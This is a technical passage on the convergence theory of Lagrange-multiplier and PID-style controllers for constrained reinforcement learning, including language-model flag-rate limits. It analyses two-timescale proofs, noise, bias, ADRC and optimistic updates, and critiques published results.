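Suppose the step size is 0.01. Over 100 updates the steps add up to 1, so $F$ moves $x$ by about $F(x)$, provided $F$ doesn't change much along the way. The noise moves $x$ by $0.01\times\sqrt{100}\times0.7=0.07$. With steps of 0.0001, the same total takes 10,000 updates, $F$ moves $x$ just as far, and the noise contributes only 0.007. As the steps get smaller, the path therefore approaches the solution of

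$$\dot x=F(x),$$

in which time is the sum of the steps so far. This is the differential-equation method. It replaces a hard question about a random sequence with an easier one about where a smooth, noiseless motion comes to rest.

The usual tool for the easier question is a Lyapunov function, a quantity $V(x)$ that keeps falling along the motion until it reaches its minimum, like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. Prashanth (2018), in *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs*, states that if $F$ never changes faster than some fixed rate, the steps and noise satisfy the conditions above, and a suitable $V$ exists, then the updates converge with probability 1 to the set where $V$ is zero. When $F$ is the downhill gradient of a loss, the loss can serve as $V$.

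The theorem gives no date by which the updates will be close to their resting point.

### Keeping the updates bounded

All of this breaks down if $x$ runs off to infinity before the steps have become small. In 2000 Vivek Borkar and Sean Meyn gave a condition that rules this out. Look at $F$ from very far away by computing

$$F_\infty(x)=\lim_{c\to\infty}\frac{F(cx)}{c}.$$

If every solution of $\dot x=F_\infty(x)$ converges to zero and zero is stable, then the noisy updates stay bounded with probability 1 under the earlier conditions on steps and noise. For $F(x)=b-ax$, the constant $b$ vanishes in the limit, so $F_\infty(x)=-ax$ and the condition holds whenever $a$ is positive.

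A multiplier driven by a flag rate doesn't satisfy this condition. The violation always lies between $-d$ and $1-d$, however large the multiplier is, so dividing it by $c$ and letting $c$ grow gives $F_\infty=0$, under which the multiplier doesn't move. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the multiplier may still stay bounded, though proving this requires a different argument.

Most proofs for constrained training use projection, which moves any value that leaves a chosen range back to the nearest point inside it. Tessler and colleagues keep the multiplier between 0 and a cap $\lambda_{\max}$ and the policy's parameters within a fixed region. *A Policy Gradient Approach for Finite Horizon Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Guin and Bhatnagar, 2022) does the same for tasks that end after a fixed number of steps. Because projection keeps these values bounded, boundedness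 needs no separate proof.

The cap on the multiplier can make the updates settle where they otherwise would not. Suppose holding a model at its limit takes a multiplier of 2, the cap is 1.5, and each unit of multiplier lowers the flag rate by one point. The multiplier rises to 1.5 and stays there, and the flag rate settles half a point above the limit. A developer therefore can't take a multiplier that stays at its cap as a sign of convergence.

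### Two speeds

Constrained training updates two things at once, and each changes the problem that the other is solving. The standard proof separates them by speed. Write $\eta_k$ for the model's step size and $\alpha_k$ for the multiplier's. Both satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, and in addition

$$\frac{\alpha_k}{\eta_k}\to0 .$$

With $\eta_k=k^{-0.6}$ and $\alpha_k=1/k$, for example, the ratio is 0.16 after 100 updates, 0.025 after 10,000 and 0.004 after a million.

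The first step of the proof is to treat the multiplier $\lambda$ as fixed. While the model's steps add up to 1, the multiplier's add up to only $\alpha_k/\eta_k$, which is small late in training, so $\lambda$ hardly moves while the model adapts. With $\lambda$ fixed, the model follows $\dot\theta=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\lambda)$ and settles at a point $\theta(\lambda)$, the behaviour that this penalty produces.

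Then it looks at the multiplier. Over the much longer time that the multiplier takes to change, the model has always caught up, so the proof treats it as settled at $\theta(\lambda)$. The multiplier then follows

$$\dot\lambda=J_C(\theta(\lambda))-d .$$

This motion has no inertia. Platt and Barr's mass on a spring could overshoot because the model was still moving when the violation reached zero, but here the model no longer moves independently of the multiplier. If a higher penalty always lowers the cost, the multiplier moves steadily towards the value at which the cost equals its limit.

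This stage also has a Lyapunov function, which is the best achievable value of the Lagrangian for a given $\lambda$. By the envelope theorem, a result from economics, a slight change in $\lambda$ changes this value only through the explicit $\lambda$ in the formula, because the model was already at its best point. The slope with respect to $\lambda$ is therefore the violation with its sign reversed, so the multiplier update is ordinary gradient descent on this best value.

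The argument extends to more than two speeds. Prashanth uses four to limit the average of the worst costs instead of the overall average. The threshold that separates the worst costs from the rest updates fastest, followed by the average of the worst costs, the policy and the multiplier. When analyzing each quantity, we can treat the slower ones as frozen and the faster ones as settled.

### What Tessler and colleagues prove

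Tessler and colleagues apply this argument to constrained reinforcement learning. By their first theorem, the policy and the multiplier converge with probability 1 to a fixed point if the step sizes meet the conditions above and the noise and iterates stay bounded.

The proof that the fixed point respects the limit uses two additional assumptions. The expected reward must be bounded for every policy, and every local minimum of the expected cost must lie within the limit. The second matters more, because it means that training a policy only to reduce cost could never get stuck above the limit. This is plausible for a robot with a torque limit, since applying no torque is always within the limit. It can fail for a language model because of the classifier alone, if false alarms keep even a perfectly safe model above the limit.

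The second theorem covers the method the paper proposes, which adds a critic (a network that predicts future penalised reward) as the fastest of three updates. The critic learns from discounted costs, where later costs count for less, but the limit applies to the original costs. The theorem therefore assumes that every local minimum of the discounted cost is within the original limit.

If these assumptions fail, the algorithm still converges to a stationary point, but that point may exceed the limit. The penalty then acts only as a regulariser of strength at most $\lambda_{\max}$. Even when the assumptions hold, neither theorem guarantees that the final policy is the best one within the limit.

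Standard two-timescale proofs also require the settled point $\theta(\lambda)$ to change smoothly as the multiplier changes, a condition Tessler and colleagues don't list. Suppose a model has two good ways to behave, with flag rates of 1% and 4%, and the limit is 2%. The best solution is to use the 1% behavior two thirds of the time and the 4% behavior one third of the time. But if the multiplier is frozen just below a switching point, the model settles at 4%, and if it is frozen just above, the model settles at 1%. No frozen multiplier makes the model settle on the mixture. During training, the multiplier hovers around the switching point, and the flag rate averages 2% over the run, but the final model's rate is 1% or 4%.

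Mixtures like this are common. Krishnamurthy and Vázquez Abad (2018) note in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning of Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Weak Derivatives* that the best policy under constraints generally has to randomise. They also note that the plain Lagrangian seldom has the local curvature a simple gradient method needs.

One remedy is regularisation, which Yu and colleagues describe in their review of related methods. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for randomising, so it moves gradually between the two behaviours instead of jumping. A quadratic penalty on the multiplier shrinks it a little at each update. Methods that use such terms have proofs of *last-iterate* convergence, which means that the final model converges, not only the average over the run. However, shrinking the multiplier leaves the model over the limit. If each update shrinks the multiplier by $\tau\lambda$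 times the step size, the multiplier settles where the violation equals $\tau\lambda$. With $\tau=0.05$ and a required multiplier of 2, the model ends 0.1 points over the limit.

The experiments in Tessler and colleagues' paper don't meet the theorems' conditions. For the simulated robots, the multiplier's learning rate was $5\times10^{-7}$, 600 times smaller than the policy's, which agrees with the theoretical advice to move the multiplier slowly. But this rate was multiplied by $1-10^{-9}$ at each update, so it fell by at most 0.1% over a run of a million samples and was effectively constant. If the run had continued forever, the learning rates would have added up to a finite total, contrary to the first Robbins–Monro condition.

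### How fast the updates converge

The proven convergence rate depends on whether the slow update has a restoring force. A *contractive* update brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor. If both updates are contractive, the best known bound on the mean squared error falls as $1/k$. A *non-expansive* update only guarantees that the two points don't move further apart. *Non-Expansive Mappings in Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Chandak, 2025) proves a rate of $k^{-1/4+\epsilon}$ when the slow update is merely non-expansive, where $\epsilon$ can be arbitrarily small.

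Lagrange multipliers can fall into the slower class because of projection. Chandak considers an objective with a single well-defined peak, a linear constraint that the multiplier enforces, and a region to which projection confines the solution. Both updates are contractive without projection, but projection can hold the solution at the edge of the region, where changing the multiplier no longer moves the solution and the multiplier's update is no longer contractive. In simulations averaged over 200 runs, the version without projection converged faster, as the theory predicts.

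The bound applies to the *squared* violation, so the bound on the violation itself falls roughly as $k^{-1/8}$. Halving it takes 256 times as many updates, though real runs may do much better than this upper limit. Chandak's result for multipliers assumes that the software has access to the exact violation at the current solution. The general theorem allows noise in both updates, so the same rate probably holds when the violation is measured with noise.

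*Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2025) analyses a constrained method in which the policy updates fastest, then the critic, then the multiplier. It proves that the critic's mean squared error, averaged over the run, falls below $\epsilon$ after about $1/\epsilon^2$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. An earlier analysis of comparable three-speed methods gave a bound of $1/\epsilon^{2.5}$.

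The improvement comes from keeping the step sizes of the policy and the critic as close as possible. They differ only by a factor that grows as $\sqrt{\ln k}$, which is 3.7 after a million updates. The multiplier is much slower, with steps of $1/k$ against roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$ for the critic. Its update also uses a running average of the cost. The lag of this average grows during training, but more slowly than the multiplier's response time, so it becomes harmless. This argument does not apply to a filter with a fixed weight in front of a fast integral term.

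This result's bounds cover the critic, the policy and the estimate of the penalised reward, but not the multiplier or the violation, so a developer can't use them to tell how soon the model will meet its limit. The fastest rate requires policy and critic steps that shrink as $1/\sqrt{k}$, apart from the logarithm. At exactly that pace, the sum of the squared steps is infinite, so the classical proof of convergence doesn't cover the setting with the best rate.

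Other work fixes the length of the run in advance and bounds the total violation. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (Germano, Stradi and colleagues, 2024) uses a constant multiplier step of about $1/\sqrt{T}$ for a run of $T$ episodes. When costs are random and the problem leaves enough slack below the limit, the total violation grows as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average per episode falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$. In less favourable problems the total grows as $T^{3/4}$. However, the total is a signed sum, so episodes below the limit cancel those above it, and a run that swings evenly around the limit would have a total violation of zero.

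The bounds measure different things, but it helps to put them on one scale by asking how much longer training must run to halve the error. Logarithms and the small $\epsilon$ are left out:

| Result | Error it bounds | How the error falls | Extra length needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both updates contractive | Distance from the solution | $k^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
| Chandak, multipliers with projection | Violation | $k^{-1/8}$ | 256 times |
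| Panda and Bhatnagar | Critic's error, averaged over the run | $k^{-1/4}$ | 16 times |
| Germano and colleagues, enough slack | Signed violation, averaged over the run | $k^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |

None of these proofs covers a large neural network. Chandak's proof assumes the fast update has a unique point where it settles. Panda and Bhatnagar use a linear critic, and Germano and colleagues assume a finite number of states and actions.

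### Constant steps and the noise floor

Most training code keeps the multiplier's gain constant. In the one-variable loop without drift, the error that remains is proportional to $\sqrt{g}$ for small gains, while the time to settle is proportional to $1/g$. Halving the noise floor therefore makes the loop four times slower. (Liu and colleagues' bound has a floor of a different origin, which clipping at zero makes worse.)

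It would be wrong to conclude that developers should always shrink the gain. The classical theorem assumes that $F$ stays the same throughout, and in training the reward keeps changing the model's behaviour. Suppose the flag rate drifts by an independent random step of 0.07 points at every update, with measurement noise of 0.7 points as before. With a gain of $1/k$, the variance of the true rate after $k$ updates is approximately

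$$\frac{\sigma_n^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_w^2\,k}{3}.$$

The first term is measurement noise, which averages out, and the second is drift that the controller has become too slow to correct. The standard deviation falls to 0.24 points after about 17 updates, almost as low as the best constant gain achieves. It then rises to 0.41 after 100 updates and 1.3 after 1,000.

Krishnamurthy and Vázquez Abad chose constant steps for this reason. They prove that as the constant step shrinks, the whole path of the policy and multiplier approaches the path of a differential equation, but not that the policy converges. For a training run, a sensible compromise is a constant step while the reward is still changing the model and a shrinking step towards the end, when there is less drift to follow and the next checkpoint may be the one released.

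### Biased measurements move the resting point

If the noise has a mean of $b$ instead of zero, the updates follow $\dot x=F(x)+b$ and converge just as smoothly to the wrong place, so the error can't be detected from the path. Han's scorer with a constant offset is the simplest case, but a bias can also arise when every cost is correct.

Prashanth meets this problem when limiting the average of the worst costs. In the earlier example of the robot that sometimes gets stuck, the worst 10% of episodes cost 210 each and the others cost 10. The obvious estimate from 20 episodes is the average of the two highest costs. But 39% of such batches contain fewer than two bad episodes, so the estimate averages 159 instead of 210. With 80 episodes it averages 184. A controller that used batches of 20 would hold the estimate at the limit while the true figure stayed well above it, and no schedule of step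 sizes would fix this. Prashanth's batch method therefore lets the batch size grow without bound during training.

### When the multiplier is too fast

The proofs require the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the model's to approach zero, but the ratio is over 100 in the default settings that Baelde checked. Shrinking step sizes would eventually correct this. If the ratio started at 117 and fell as $k^{-0.4}$, as it does with the step sizes in the earlier example, it would take about 4.7 million updates to reach one quarter, the point at which oscillation stops in Baelde's example. Stooke and colleagues' long robot runs had about 3,000 updates.

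At the opposite extreme, the multiplier could be so fast that it settles before the model changes. With a cap, it would equal $\lambda_{\max}$ whenever the measurement was above the limit and zero whenever it was below. The model would get a fixed penalty that switches on and off, and measurement noise would cause much of the switching.

Speed is harder to choose when there are several constraints. *LOCU* (2026), which proposes a competing method, tested PID multipliers on a task with several constraints, using gains similar to those in Stooke and colleagues' experiments. Only a narrow range of settings, such as an integral gain of 0.001, kept the costs fairly steady near their limits. All the multipliers act on one policy, so a change in one penalty disturbs the other costs before their own multipliers can respond.

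A proportional term reduces the need for separate speeds. Krishnamurthy and Vázquez Abad update the policy and the multiplier with the same step size $\epsilon$. Their rules for the penalty and the stored multiplier are algebraically the same as the partial moves of Liu and colleagues, with $\beta=\epsilon/\rho$, so $\rho$ is again a proportional gain. They first wrote their paper in 2004, long before the basic rule's recent use against noise. If $\rho$ is large enough, it supplies the curvature that the plain Lagrangian lacks. In the example with two behaviours, the penalty now rises as soon as the model uses the 4% behaviour too often and falls when the model uses it too rarely, so the mixture itself becomes a stable resting point. Optimistic updates, which extrapolate from the latest change in the violation, can also converge without separate speeds.

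### Proportional and derivative noise never dies out

As the integral gain shrinks, the stored multiplier becomes steadier, but the proportional gain has to stay fixed to keep adding damping. At a gain of 1 per percentage point, the proportional term passes on 0.7 of noise at the millionth update, the same as at the first.

The model can still converge. The penalty affects the model only through the model's own small steps, and if the proportional error has zero mean given the past, it acts like extra noise in the model's gradient. A model that moves 1% of the way to its target at each update averages over many penalties, which reduces a jitter of 0.7 to about 0.05. If the model's steps shrink as the theorem requires, the jitter's effect on the model goes to zero even though the multiplier keeps jumping. A jumpy multiplier late in training therefore does not by itself mean that the model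 is unstable.

The derivative term breaks the condition on the noise. Its error is $K_D(n_k-n_{k-1})$, and by update $k$ the previous error $n_{k-1}$ has already happened, so the mean given the past is $-K_D\,n_{k-1}$ and not zero. Fortunately this predictability helps. If the model's step size $\eta$ and the direction of its response stay about the same, the errors cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta\,K_D\,(n_k-n_{k-1})=\eta\,K_D\,(n_K-n_0).$$

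With $\eta=0.01$ and $K_D=1$, the total error from the derivative term stays near 0.01 regardless of the number of updates, while uncorrected errors from the proportional term add up to 0.07 after 100 updates.

By the same arithmetic, a one-step derivative term with a fixed gain becomes less useful as the model's steps shrink. The real change in cost between updates shrinks too, so the useful part of the term fades while its noise stays the same size. In the limit that the theorems describe, the term has no effect. Its benefits come in the early, fast part of training, which the theorems don't cover.

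Stooke and colleagues' one-sided derivative lacks the advantage of cancelling errors, because clipping leaves only the upward ones.

### When one batch does two jobs

So far we have assumed that the proportional error has zero mean and is independent of the model's gradient. In most training code, the second assumption is false. The software computes the flag rate from a batch, uses it to set the multiplier, and then trains the model on the same batch. A batch that happens to have many flagged responses produces both a high multiplier and a strong gradient against flagged responses. The two errors multiply, and their product doesn't average to zero.

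For a yes-or-no cost the size of the effect is easy to derive. Let $c_i$ be 1 if response $i$ is flagged and 0 otherwise, and let $S_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i)$ be the direction that makes response $y_i$ more likely. A plain policy gradient estimates the gradient of the flag rate $J_C$ by averaging $c_iS_i$ over the $N$ responses. The expected value of $c_iS_i$ is $\nabla J_C$, and because $c_i^2=c_i$, the expected value of $c_i^2S_i$ is $\nabla J_C$ too. For independent responses,

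$$\mathrm{Cov}\Bigl(\frac1N\sum_i c_i,\;\frac1N\sum_i c_iS_i\Bigr)=\frac{\mathrm{E}[c^2S]-\mathrm{E}[c]\,\mathrm{E}[cS]}{N}=\frac{1-J_C}{N}\,\nabla J_C .$$

The proportional term multiplies this by $K_P$. On average, the model therefore trains as if the multiplier were larger by

$$\frac{K_P\,(1-J_C)}{N}.$$

With 400 responses, a flag rate of 2% and a gain of 1 per percentage point (100 if rates are written as fractions), the extra multiplier is 0.245. With 32 responses and a flag rate of 10%, the same gain adds 2.8. An unfiltered derivative term adds a similar amount for its own gain. The integral term adds very little because its gain per update is small.

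Krishnamurthy and Vázquez Abad derive the general version. Their differential equation has an extra drift term equal to $\rho$ times the covariance between the constraint estimate and its gradient. This term is of order $1/N$, and they identify it as the main source of bias in small batches.

For yes-or-no costs, the extra push points in exactly the same direction as the ordinary penalty, so the integral term can shrink to compensate, as it does for the one-sided derivative's excess. The extra push does harm only if the required multiplier is smaller than the multiplier it adds.

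Other costs are less forgiving. The same derivation gives a covariance of

$$\frac{1}{N}\bigl(\nabla\mathrm{Var}(c)+J_C\,\nabla J_C\bigr),$$

so the proportional term also penalises the *variance* of the cost. No change in the multiplier can cancel that, and it shifts the final policy. For the robot that sometimes gets stuck, the shift would favour fewer very expensive episodes. Many developers would welcome this, but they would be getting it by accident, in an amount that depends on the batch size.

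Smoothing reduces the effect because only the newest measurement comes from the batch that trains the model. With Stooke and colleagues' smoothing of 0.95, that measurement has a weight of 5%, and the extra multiplier falls from 0.245 to 0.012. Krishnamurthy and Vázquez Abad tested smoothing on a simulated system with two states and three actions. They used batches of ten observations and changed the system's behaviour after 400 batches. Without smoothing, the policy adapted quickly but with a large bias. Reducing the weight on new data to 0.5 and then 0.1 made the bias smaller but slowed adaptation.

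In their theory, the bias disappears if the filter's weight shrinks more slowly than the step size $\epsilon$, for example as $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Setting the weight to exactly $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ in that test, where the step size was $2\times10^{-7}$, would give a lag of over 2,200 batches, which is longer than the whole 1,200-batch run.

A simpler remedy is to use the previous batch's flag rate, which removes the correlation but adds one update of delay. The delay has little effect on a controller with moderate gains. A developer can avoid it by giving each response a proportional penalty based on the flag rate of the other 399 responses. This method is exact for a single gradient step on independent responses, but only approximate for methods such as PPO that take several steps on each batch.

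### No theorem for the full controller

There seems to be no published theorem that covers the integral, proportional and derivative terms together with measurement noise. The closest results each leave something out:

| Work | Terms | Noisy violation? | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues | Integral | Yes | Convergence to a point within the limit, with shrinking steps |
| Krishnamurthy and Vázquez Abad | Integral, proportional | Yes | The path approaches a differential equation as the constant step shrinks |
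| Liu and colleagues | Integral, proportional | Yes | An error bound with a noise floor, for convex problems |
| Centorrino and colleagues | All three | No | Convergence in continuous time |

*A Unified Control-Theoretic Framework for Saddle-Point Dynamics in Constrained Optimization* (2026) also treats all three terms, again in continuous time and with exact measurements. It shows that, for equality constraints, every point where the controlled system comes to rest is a stationary point of the original problem. Stooke and colleagues' own analysis is also in continuous time. It explains the damping but does not prove that noisy training converges.

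A theorem for a two-sided derivative term and shrinking steps can probably be proved, since the errors cancel in pairs. It would reveal little about the controller people use, because the derivative term disappears as the steps shrink. A useful theorem would have to keep the gains fixed, allow for the one-sided derivative and the clipping at zero, and give the model's distance from the limit after a few thousand updates. Until someone proves one, the evidence that the full controller works on noisy measurements is experimental.

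## Predicting the next measurement: observers and optimistic updates

A derivative term reacts early by measuring how fast the cost is rising, but most of the change it measures between two updates is noise. Two recent methods try to react early in other ways. One keeps a running estimate of whatever is pushing the cost up, and the other adds the latest change in the violation to the ordinary multiplier update. Both reduce algebraically to the familiar integral, proportional and derivative gains, so the earlier noise calculations apply.

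### A target that tightens gradually

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* takes the first approach. ADRC stands for active disturbance rejection control, which engineers developed for machines that are hard to model. The "disturbance" is everything other than the multiplier that changes the cost.

A model that starts far above its limit has a large violation from the first update, and the multiplier can build up too much penalty. ADRC avoids this by starting the target $r$ at the current cost and moving it smoothly to the limit $d$:

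$$\ddot r=-2c\,\dot r-c^2(r-d).$$

The constant $c$ sets how fast the target moves. If the flag rate is steady at 4%, the limit is 2% and $c$ is 0.1, the target falls to 3.5% after 10 updates, 2.8% after 20 and 2.1% after 50.

The target also starts with the cost's current slope, which is risky when measurements are noisy. With 400 responses per update and a flag rate of 4%, the difference between two raw measurements has a standard error of 1.39 percentage points. An error of that size in the starting slope shifts the target by 5.1 points at update 10, more than twice the distance to the limit.

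### The observer and the multiplier formula

ADRC assumes that the multiplier acts on the acceleration of the cost $x$:

$$\ddot x=f-\lambda ,$$

where $f$ is the disturbance. Nobody can measure $f$ directly, but it equals $\ddot x+\lambda$, so the software can infer it by comparing how the cost moved with how the multiplier should have moved it. An extended state observer does this continuously. Its estimate $\hat f$ follows

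$$\dot{\hat f}=\omega_o\,(f-\hat f),$$

which makes it an exponential moving average of the disturbance with a lag of $1/\omega_o$. The observer gain $\omega_o$ sets how quickly the estimate adapts.

Write $\varepsilon=x-r$ for the distance from the target. The multiplier cancels the estimated disturbance and adds two corrections with gains $k_1$ and $k_2$:

$$\lambda=k_1\varepsilon+k_2\dot\varepsilon+\hat f-\ddot r .$$

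Substituting the observer's equation and integrating gives $\hat f=\omega_o\,(\dot\varepsilon+k_2\varepsilon+k_1\!\int\!\varepsilon)$, so

$$\lambda=(k_1+\omega_o k_2)\,\varepsilon+\omega_o k_1\!\int\!\varepsilon+(k_2+\omega_o)\,\dot\varepsilon-\ddot r .$$

Once the target has reached the limit, this is an ordinary PID controller, and the observer's only remaining effect is a particular choice of gains. With fixed gains and a fixed target, PID control and ADRC are nearly the same family, although the paper presents PID control as a special case of ADRC. Any PID controller that is stable in this model, meaning $K_PK_D>K_I$, can be rewritten in ADRC form. ADRC's real additions are the moving target and a rule that sets $\omega_o$ during training.

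### Is the error smaller at every frequency?

The paper's main theorem states that the observer's estimate of the disturbance, $\hat f$, has a smaller error at every frequency than the integral term alone. The algebra holds for any positive gains, but both estimates come from the same loop, and the integral term is one part of $\hat f$. The theorem therefore shows that this part is a worse estimate without the others. A PID controller with the same gains and target would compute the same multiplier, so the theorem does not show that ADRC has any advantage over PID.

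Another claim in the theorem is that the phase lag is smaller when $\omega_o$ is large enough. The proof uses $\arctan(\omega/\omega_o)$ as the phase of $s/(s+\omega_o)$ at frequency $\omega$, but the correct phase is 90 degrees minus that. With the correct phases, the stated inequality holds only where $\omega^2<k_1-k_2^2$, however large $\omega_o$ is. For the default gains of $k_1=0.1$ and $k_2=0.01$, it holds only for cycles longer than about 20 updates.

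The observer lags slow changes only slightly less than the integral term does. Its estimate $\hat f$ trails a steady trend by $1/\omega_o$ updates, and the integral term trails it by $1/\omega_o+k_2/k_1$, a difference of a tenth of an update at the default gains.

### What measurement noise does

The theorem treats $x$ and its slope as exact. In training, both come from samples, and $\omega_o$ multiplies the slope directly. With the default gains and measurement noise of 0.7 points, the proportional and derivative terms together pass on this much noise before any filtering:

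| Observer gain $\omega_o$ | $K_P$ | $K_I$ | $K_D$ | Noise in the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 10.01 | 10.0 |

Raising the observer gain mostly raises the derivative gain, so this is a conventional derivative term after all, and an aggressive one.

The paper's settings list the same smoothing of 0.95 for ADRC as for PID control, and a ten-update delay in the derivative. If the code applies both, the noise in the derivative term falls to about a seventh of the noise in a single measurement, though it still grows in proportion to $\omega_o$. The slope estimate is then 24 updates old, so the observer's nominal lag of one update at $\omega_o=1$ is only a small part of the total delay.

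The derivative is also one-sided, so noise raises the multiplier on average even when the cost is not changing. For the robot that sometimes gets stuck, where a 13-episode average has a standard error of 17, the filtered derivative term with $\omega_o=1$ adds an average of about 1 to the multiplier in this way.

An appendix discusses sampling error, but its bound hides this effect. It bounds the distance from the target by a multiple of $L_f/\omega_o$, where $L_f$ is the fastest rate at which the disturbance can change. Small batches enter only by increasing $L_f$, as if the noise were real movement in the cost, so a higher observer gain always improves the bound. A complete bound would need a second term that grows with $\omega_o$, and the best $\omega_o$ would balance the two terms, as the Kalman gain does. The appendix also notes correctly that clipping the multiplier at zero cannot enlarge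 any individual error, but clipping still raises the multiplier's average.

The rule for setting $\omega_o$ is more worrying. It estimates how sensitive the disturbance is to the cost from

$$L_1\approx\max_t\left|\frac{\ddot x(t+1)-\ddot x(t)}{x(t+1)-x(t)}\right| .$$

The numerator combines four measurements, and its noise is 4.5 times that of a single one. The denominator is often close to zero by chance. The estimate is the maximum ratio over the whole run, so one near-zero denominator raises it permanently. Larger batches barely help while noise dominates, since they shrink the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. If the true rate stayed constant and the software used raw measurements, the largest ratio after 100 updates would typically exceed 200. The rule then requires $\omega_o$ to exceed $(L_1-k_1)/k_2$, which is over 20,000 at the default gains. The multiplier would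 jump between zero and its cap of 100. The published training results look nothing like that, so the code presumably limits $\omega_o$ or smooths its inputs heavily.

One experiment added noise on purpose, on a simulated swimming robot with a cost limit of 25:

| Added noise | Violation rate in training | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3% | 20.8 | 35.7 |
| 2 | 10.9% | 21.9 | 22.4 |
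| 5 | 5.9% | 8.0 | 16.2 |
| 10 | 24.0% | 19.9 | 12.4 |

The paper calls this robust because every violation rate is below the 35.4% of PID control. But the PID figure comes from runs without added noise, and those runs earned a reward of 27.7, more than ADRC earned at any nonzero noise level. Noise cut ADRC's reward by up to 65%. A lasting, unneeded penalty could explain the very low cost at a noise level of 5, but not the rise at 10. The experiment did not vary $\omega_o$, so it does not isolate the observer's effect.

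### The experiments behind the headline figures

The main experiments used three simulated robots (a car, a racecar and a four-legged "ant") on four tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five runs per setting. They tested four training algorithms on each of the 12 robot-task combinations. PPO and TRPO learn only from fresh experience, while DDPG and TD3 reuse stored experience. The violation rate is the share of training episodes that exceed the cost limit.

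The reductions of 74%, 89% and 67% all come from a comparison with PID control in one setting, a racecar driving to goals under PPO. The violation rate fell from 79.3% to 20.4%, the average violation from 23.9 to 2.5, and the average cost from 46.4 to 15.4. These results use $k_1=0.01$, the best of three values tried.

An appendix table lists the same three ADRC results for a different task, a car pushing a box, and a different algorithm, TRPO. If those labels were correct, the reductions relative to PID control on that task would be only 47%, 48% and 30%. The main text's labels are probably the correct ones, because several other tables list the results for the neighbouring value of $k_1$ under the racecar task.

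The figures are a best case. On the racecar task, with the default $k_1=0.1$ and five runs, ADRC reduced the violation rate by 35%, the average violation by 55% and the average cost by 39% compared with PID control. The average cost during training was still 30, above the limit.

The wider results are more convincing than the headline result. ADRC had a lower violation rate than PID control in 39 of the 48 combinations of robot, task and algorithm, and tied in two. All seven losses came with DDPG or TD3. ADRC clearly beat this PID baseline at least with PPO and TRPO, which train on fresh experience, and where it had the lower rate in 23 of 24 combinations.

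The PID baseline could easily have been tuned better. It used $K_P=0.1$, $K_I=0.01$ and $K_D=0.01$ on every task. In the paper's own model, a PID controller is stable only if $K_PK_D$ exceeds $K_I$, and here the product is 0.001. Counting the ten-update difference as ten times the slope raises it to 0.01, exactly on the boundary, where oscillations never die out. This result shouldn't be taken too literally, because the model also predicts that ADRC's default gains leave each swing 90% as large as the last, whatever the observer gain, and real training presumably has friction that the model lacks. But on the box-pushing task with PPO, raising $K_D$ to 1 did cut the PID violation rate from 67% to 51%, although the average violation grew.

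The ablations, which remove one component at a time, support the same conclusion. Fixing the target at the limit leaves a PID controller whose gains the software sets during training. In all four tests, this version had a lower violation rate than the PID baseline, for example 32% against 45% on the racecar task with TRPO. Keeping the moving target but using the baseline's gains helped less, reducing the rate to 41%. The full method reached 29%. Much of ADRC's advantage therefore seems to come from different gains. Testing a PID controller with the gains ADRC ends up using would settle this, but the paper does not include that test.

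The method also still needs tuning. On the racecar task with PPO, the violation rate ranged from 20% to 70% as $k_1$ went from 0.01 to 1, and from 33% to 63% across five values of $c$.

Lower cost is not always better either, since the aim is to earn as much reward as possible within the limit. On a hopping robot trained with TRPO, ADRC cut the violation rate from 39% to 1%, but it also lowered the average cost to 12, less than half the limit, and earned 25% less reward during training. In a separate test of finished policies on the same robot, ADRC earned more reward than PID control, so it remains unclear how much reward is lost by keeping cost so far below the limit.

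### Optimistic updates

The second approach needs no model of the cost. It assumes that the next violation will differ from this one by as much as this one differed from the last:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k+\alpha\,(2e_k-e_{k-1})=\lambda_k+\alpha e_k+\alpha\,(e_k-e_{k-1}).$$

If the violation has just risen from 0.5 to 1 point, the multiplier moves as though the violation were already 1.5 points. Optimisation researchers call this an optimistic update.

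Adding up the steps shows what it does. The changes $e_k-e_{k-1}$ cancel in pairs, and apart from a starting constant the multiplier is

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\alpha\sum_{j\le k}e_j+\alpha\,e_k .$$

Sohrabi and colleagues point out that this is a proportional-integral controller with $K_P=K_I=\alpha$. The formula seems to contain a derivative term only because it gives the multiplier's *step*, and a proportional term changes in proportion to the change in the violation.

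The noise in each step is $\alpha(2n_k-n_{k-1})$, the same combination that equal proportional and derivative gains produce. For independent errors its variance is $5\,\alpha^2\sigma^2$, five times that of an ordinary step. The extra noise does not build up, because each step cancels part of the previous step's error. A measurement one point above the true rate adds $2\alpha$ to the multiplier, and the next update removes $\alpha$. Over 100 steps, the variance of the total is $104\,\alpha^2\sigma^2$, compared with $100\,\alpha^2\sigma^2$ for the ordinary update.

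The weakness of the optimistic update is that it ties the two gains together. In the frictionless model from the discussion of proportional gain, the noise that keeps circulating as oscillation depends on $K_I/K_P$, and here that ratio is always 1. The variance of the true flag rate works out exactly as

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{2+3q}{4-3q},\qquad q=r\alpha ,$$

where $r$ is again the effect of one unit of multiplier on the flag rate per update. This never falls below $\sigma^2/2$. With noise of 0.7 points, the true rate fluctuates by at least 0.49 points whatever the step size. A separate proportional gain ten times the integral gain brought that down to 0.16 in the same model. Optimism stabilises a loop that would otherwise diverge, but it provides very little damping.

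### Convergence of the final model

Training a language model usually involves some friction, because the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) study this case in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* and make the updates to both the model and the multiplier optimistic.

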